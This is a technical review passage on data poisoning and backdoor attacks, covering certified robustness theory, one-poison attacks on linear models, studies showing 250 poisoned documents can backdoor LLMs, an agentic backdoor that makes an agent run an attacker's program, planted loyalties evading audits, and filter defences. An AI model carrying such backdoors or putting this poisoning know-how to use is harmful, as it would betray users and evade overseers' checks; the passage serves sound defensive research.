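DPA's certificate shows that poisoning did not change a prediction, but the prediction may still be wrong. For example, poisoning cannot change the predictions of a model that gives every input the same label, whatever its training data. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) instead certifies that a prediction is correct, provided that the true rule belongs to a known class and the adversary has corrupted at most a fraction ε of the data.

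The true rule makes no errors on the clean data, so it makes errors on at most a fraction ε of the received data. The learner considers every rule in the class that meets this condition. If they all give an input the same label, that label must be correct.

For example, suppose the inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and the label is 1 above an unknown threshold that is actually 0.5. For ε = 0.01, any threshold with at most 1% errors on the received data has at most 2% errors on the clean data, so apart from sampling error it lies between 0.48 and 0.52. These thresholds all agree outside that interval, so the learner can certify at least 96% of inputs whatever the adversary does. Balcan and colleagues prove that no learner can certify a larger region in general, because the adversary can hide which low-error rule is true wherever those rules disagree.

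To check an input, the learner can add many copies of it to the data with one label, find the rule with the fewest errors, and repeat this for every other possible label. Finding that rule can be intractable, but Balcan and colleagues give a polynomial-time method for linear classifiers when the inputs have a log-concave distribution.

The method can't certify any prediction of a network large enough to fit any set of labels, because for every input, some setting of the weights fits the rest of the data and gives that input the opposite label. DPA can still certify that such a network's prediction is stable, because its guarantee relies on vote counts and doesn't depend on which rules the network can represent.

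## Backdoors that leave the clean loss unchanged

Unlike a rare input, an input that contains an attacker's trigger may add nothing to the clean loss. A model can therefore have the lowest possible clean loss and still do what the attacker wants whenever the trigger appears. Experiments on language models show that poisoning a tiny share of the training data can be enough to plant such a backdoor.

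### Inputs with probability zero

Suppose inputs with the trigger have probability zero under the clean distribution D. F(w) is an average over D, so the model's outputs on those inputs don't affect it. The gradient and Hessian of F are also averages over D, so they don't constrain these outputs either. Two models that agree on every clean input have the same clean loss and the same test error, even if only one has a backdoor. If one is an exact global minimiser of F, so is the other.

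The linear model whose second feature is 0 in all clean data is an example. If the first feature has mean 0 and variance 1, and the target equals the first feature, then

F(w) = ½(w₁ − 1)².

This function satisfies the PL condition with μ = 1. The point w = (1, 50) has zero gradient, no negative curvature and zero excess loss, but changing the second feature of an input from 0 to 1 raises the prediction by 50.

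Weight decay makes this example strongly convex, and its only minimiser has w₂ = 0. But w₂ can still be large where the gradient is small. With λ = 0.0005, a gradient bound of 0.1 only guarantees that w₂ is between −200 and 200.

### Spare capacity

An attacker can use this freedom only if the model can represent the correct rule and the backdoor together. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) measure this with memorization capacity, the largest number of separate sets of inputs to which the learner could assign any combination of labels while agreeing with the correct rule on clean data with probability 1.

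Suppose inputs have d features but all clean inputs lie in a subspace of dimension s, as can happen when some pixels are always black. The capacity of linear classifiers is then at least d − s, so with 784 pixels and a subspace of dimension 700, an attacker could plant 84 backdoors at once. If the clean data instead fills a convex region, the capacity of linear classifiers through the origin is zero, because any change to the classifier inside the region also misclassifies some clean inputs.

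Manoj and Blum prove that an attack of this type is possible exactly when the attacker's triggers can reach at least one such set. Their learner fits its training data perfectly, including the planted examples. With on the order of 10V planted examples, where V is the VC dimension, it also gives the attacker's label to 90% of new inputs with the trigger. The number of planted examples needed does not depend on the amount of clean data, so the poisoned fraction can be arbitrarily small.

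For some learners, a single planted example is enough. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, consider linear classifiers that minimise

½‖w‖² + C × (sum of the hinge losses).

The attacker adds one training example with label 1 whose input is orthogonal to all clean inputs and longer than 1/√C. Training then splits into two independent problems. The part of w that acts on clean data is the same as without the attack, and the other part gives the planted example a score of 1. If clean scores lie between −B and B, adding B times the planted input to any clean input raises its score by B, which is enough to give it label 1.

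If the clean data spans every direction, the attacker can choose a random one, but the proof then requires a planted example whose length grows roughly in proportion to the number of training examples. Peinemann and colleagues report that much shorter examples work on real datasets. They also extend the proof to sufficiently wide ReLU networks without biases. They do not study whether a filter would detect the planted example.

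Limiting a model's spare capacity can expose an attack. Manoj and Blum consider linearly separable data with margin γ, the largest distance that a linear classifier can keep between its boundary and every clean example. If the trigger moves inputs by at most γ, and the clean and planted sets are large enough, no weight vector of length at most 1/γ can achieve zero margin error on both sets. A learner restricted to such vectors therefore has nonzero training error, a sign that the data may be corrupted.

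### 250 poisoned documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reports the largest experiment of this kind at the time. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each model on about 20 tokens (words or word fragments) per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for the largest. For the two smaller sizes, they also trained models on half and twice as many tokens per parameter.

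The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a short trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens. Souly and colleagues scattered 100, 250 or 500 such documents at random through the training data. They trained 72 models in total, using three random seeds for each configuration.

Each model continued 300 text openings with and without the trigger. An attack counted as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the continuations, which is high for unpredictable text, by more than 50. The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

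The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but this did not weaken the attack.

Further tests used a backdoor that made Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, switch from English to German. Success again depended much more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data. A backdoored model's scores on eight standard benchmarks were within one percentage point of the original's. The number of poisoned examples also mattered much more than their share in fine-tuning, where developers train an existing model further on a smaller dataset. GPT-3.5-turbo learned to switch languages more than 80% of the time after 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset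 had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

These backdoors are simple, and the models are small by current standards. Training aimed at the planted behaviour also weakened the attacks. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the backdoored Pythia model on German questions with English answers, and the language switch almost disappeared. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 such examples cut the attack's success rate to below 30%.

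### How small the error floor would be

For the largest model, with 13 billion parameters, ε is 0.0000016 and √ε is about 0.0013. For the smallest, with 600 million parameters, √ε is about 0.0059. A gradient bound of order σ√ε would have a tiny floor for both models. The largest model's floor would be less than a quarter of the smallest's, although the backdoor works equally well in both.

This is only an illustration, because Souly and colleagues used ordinary training and did not check the theorems' assumptions, such as a bounded gradient spread. The percentages are also based on tokens, whereas ε is based on examples. Even if every token were an independent example, sampling error would be far larger than the error from corruption. Sampling error is of order σ√(d/N), or about 0.22σ for every model size with 20 tokens per parameter.

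Sever's stopping rule shows why a filter with such a guarantee can leave the poison in place. Sever stops filtering once the average score is at most 12σ². If the clean examples contribute σ², planted gradients that make up a fraction ε of the data can each have length σ√(11/ε) without pushing the average above that limit. For ε = 0.0000016, that length is about 2,600σ. The theorem only has to prevent planted gradients from hiding a large clean gradient, and these are too few to do that, even though they are extreme outliers.

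The clean loss is even less sensitive to a small amount of poison. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, analyse a smooth loss near a minimum with positive curvature in every direction. If the average poisoned gradient at that minimum is g, training on the mixture moves the minimum by about εg divided by the curvature. Since the clean loss is flat at its minimum, it rises only by order ε². With curvature 1, g = 1,000 and ε = 0.0000016, the minimum moves by 0.0016 and the clean loss rises by about 0.0000013.

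In a direction absent from the clean data, the curvature is zero, so this calculation does not apply and the parameters can move a long way without changing the clean loss. Halder and colleagues also found that real language models do not follow the ε² law. The increase in clean perplexity followed a non-integer power of ε that varied with model size and training time. They used larger poisoned fractions than backdoor studies do and did not test for backdoors.

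### Backdoors that survive later training

After pretraining, developers normally train a language model further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor can survive this stage. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer.

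The backdoor made the agent download and run a program from the attacker's website. One trigger was a string of rare characters that the attacker would have to place where the agent reads it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear in a user's own request. The most effective poison described the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose, for example in a note about a software update. The table shows the share of test prompts for which at least one of 32 attempts produced the attacker's command.

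| Parameters | File path trigger | Rare characters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Without a trigger, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of attempts. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. Neither the clean loss nor an ordinary test of abilities would expose this backdoor.

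This attack needed far more poison than the gibberish attack. A share of 0.1% corresponds to about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents and the rare characters as trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command for only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. So 250 is not a general threshold. Larger models were more vulnerable, but all three sizes were trained on the same amount of data, so the experiment does not test whether extra clean data dilutes the poison. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) also found a larger model easier to attack, since in fine-tuning a model with 7 billion parameters needed fewer poisoned examples than one with 1.5 billion.

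Other backdoors are easier to remove. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), the attacker poisoned 2% of the examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests. The trigger then worked over 90% of the time, but later training on clean human preferences deactivated it. Hu and colleagues trained on similar preference data, which hardly changed their attack's success rate. This is probably because such data trains a model to refuse harmful requests, which directly opposes the first backdoor, but contains little about running commands. The training that removed the language switch in Pythia likewise corrected the planted behaviour directly.

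### Clean data that strengthens a backdoor

Adding clean data lowers ε and with it the error floor, but it can make a backdoor stronger. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which a language model instructed to answer only in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered ordinary questions in German. Adding 100,000 lists for other users, written without the German instruction, cut the poisoned share of the training data from 100% to about 5%. With this mixture, the second copy answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never if it didn't.

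Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation based on regression with a penalty on large weights. Suppose the tendency to answer in German is 3a + b, where a is the weight of the number task and b is the weight of the name Michael. The factor 3 makes the task the stronger feature. The poisoned examples contain both features and require 3a + b = 1. The smallest weights that satisfy this are a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, so the name alone has little effect. Adding the clean examples, which contain only the task, also requires 3a = 0. This leaves a = 0 and b = 1, so the name accounts for the whole effect.

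The same thing happened with an image classifier. Clarke and colleagues put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. Without clean images of those digits in the training data, the patch made the classifier read 9.8% of other digits as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled, unpatched images of 0 to 4 raised this to 60.5%.

The language-model attack still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples, so clean data does not replace poison entirely. But a developer who tests a suspicious dataset by training on it alone may find nothing wrong, even though the same data creates a backdoor when mixed into a larger dataset.

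### Rare inputs in federated learning

A backdoor's trigger can be a rare input with no artificial mark. *Attack of the Tails* (2020) introduced edge-case backdoors, which cause errors on inputs that look easy but rarely occur in training or test data. In federated learning, an attacker who controlled some of the devices could plant these backdoors in models for several tasks, including image classification and text prediction.

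Robust aggregation can block such an attack in the simplest case. If a weight affects the model's output only on the rare inputs, and no honest worker has any of those inputs, then every honest gradient is zero in that coordinate. The coordinate-wise median is therefore also zero, as long as most workers are honest. In a real network, the weights that process rare inputs usually process common ones too, so honest gradients vary in those coordinates and dishonest workers can hide a small, persistent bias within that variation.

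*Attack of the Tails* also gives theoretical reasons to expect that a general defence will be difficult. It proves that a model robust to backdoors would, in general, also be robust to adversarial examples, inputs with small changes designed to cause errors. Achieving robustness to adversarial examples was already a major open problem. The paper also argues that probably no efficient algorithm can detect every backdoor in a finished model. Researchers have continued to develop attacks with more natural triggers, such as the semantics-aware attack on federated learning in *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026).

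### Whether filters catch backdoors anyway

A filter may remove poison that its theorem does not cover. For example, Sever's theorem limits only the clean gradient, but its filter scores individual examples and could remove planted ones if their gradients stand out. Experiments are needed to determine whether they do.

Tran, Li and Madry proposed a closely related filter in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018). For each label, it applies Sever's calculation to a trained network's internal representations of the examples instead of their gradients. According to Manoj and Blum, the filter separates most planted examples from most clean ones under certain conditions, which held in several realistic tests. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the filter to models of program code, where poisoning 1% of the data gave attackers a 100% success rate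 when there was no defence.

An attacker can make poisoned images hard to separate from clean ones. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the poisoned images have internal representations close to those of clean images with the same label. The researchers tested the spectral filter on sets of 800 images, of which 100 were poisoned, and let it flag 135. Random choice would catch about 17 poisoned images on average. In most of the tests the filter caught none, and at best it caught about half.

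A training method can limit the effect of each example instead of removing examples. Hong and colleagues tested this idea in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020), after finding that poisoned gradients tend to be longer than clean ones and to point in different directions. They used differentially private training, which shortens long gradients and adds noise. It made targeted attacks with a single poisoned example less successful, and attackers who used several examples needed more of them. It did not stop such attacks completely, and Geiping and colleagues found that strong protection of this kind greatly reduces accuracy.

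*GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest recent results for a gradient filter. For each fine-tuning example, the filter computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the output layer's weight matrix. It then scores how evenly the gradient's size is spread over its 16 largest singular values, from near 0 if one value dominates to 1 if all are equal. Poisoned examples had higher scores than clean ones.

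Zhao and colleagues tested the filter on Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, using four question-answering datasets and four attacks. With 10% poisoned data and no defence, the attacks succeeded between 50% and 99.5% of the time. The filter detected every poisoned example and reduced the success rate to zero in all 16 combinations of dataset and attack. It also detected every poisoned example when the poisoned share ranged from 1% to 90%. It wrongly removed about 9% of the clean examples on one dataset and fewer than 0.1% on another.

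The length of the answers may explain part of this success. The gradient matrix is a sum of one term per output token, each with only one nonzero singular value, so a one-word answer gives a low score. All four attacks added the same sentence with a malicious link to the answer, which adds many terms to the sum. A backdoor that replaces one short answer with another could be harder to detect.

The timing of the filter also matters, because Sever's scores can miss planted examples that the network has already memorised. Zhao and colleagues avoid this problem by computing gradients before fine-tuning begins. They did not test pretraining, where the poisoned share of the data can be thousands of times smaller than 1%.

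Some screening methods do not use gradients. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes language models with a planted loyalty that tests of their answers detected at most 3.3% of the time. Another language model read the training data and rated how suspicious each example was. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven examples with the highest rating were poisoned. When about 3% was poisoned, one in three of the examples with the highest rating was.

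Manoj and Blum prove that filtering out planted examples is as hard as learning a classifier that resists all possible triggers, assuming the learner knows what those triggers are and only a limited fraction of the data is corrupted. An algorithm that removes enough planted examples yields such a classifier, and an algorithm that learns such a classifier yields a filter. The equivalence concerns how much data is needed, and it extends to computing time only if the learner can efficiently minimise the worst-case loss over all possible triggers.

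Even an imperfect filter for pretraining data makes a poisoning attack harder, though Hu and colleagues argue that filters need to catch nearly all the poison because so little of it is enough. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents worked and 100 did not, so removing 60% of the 250 would probably have stopped the attack. If a filter catches 99% of poisoned documents, an attacker who needs 250 to get through must plant about 25,000.
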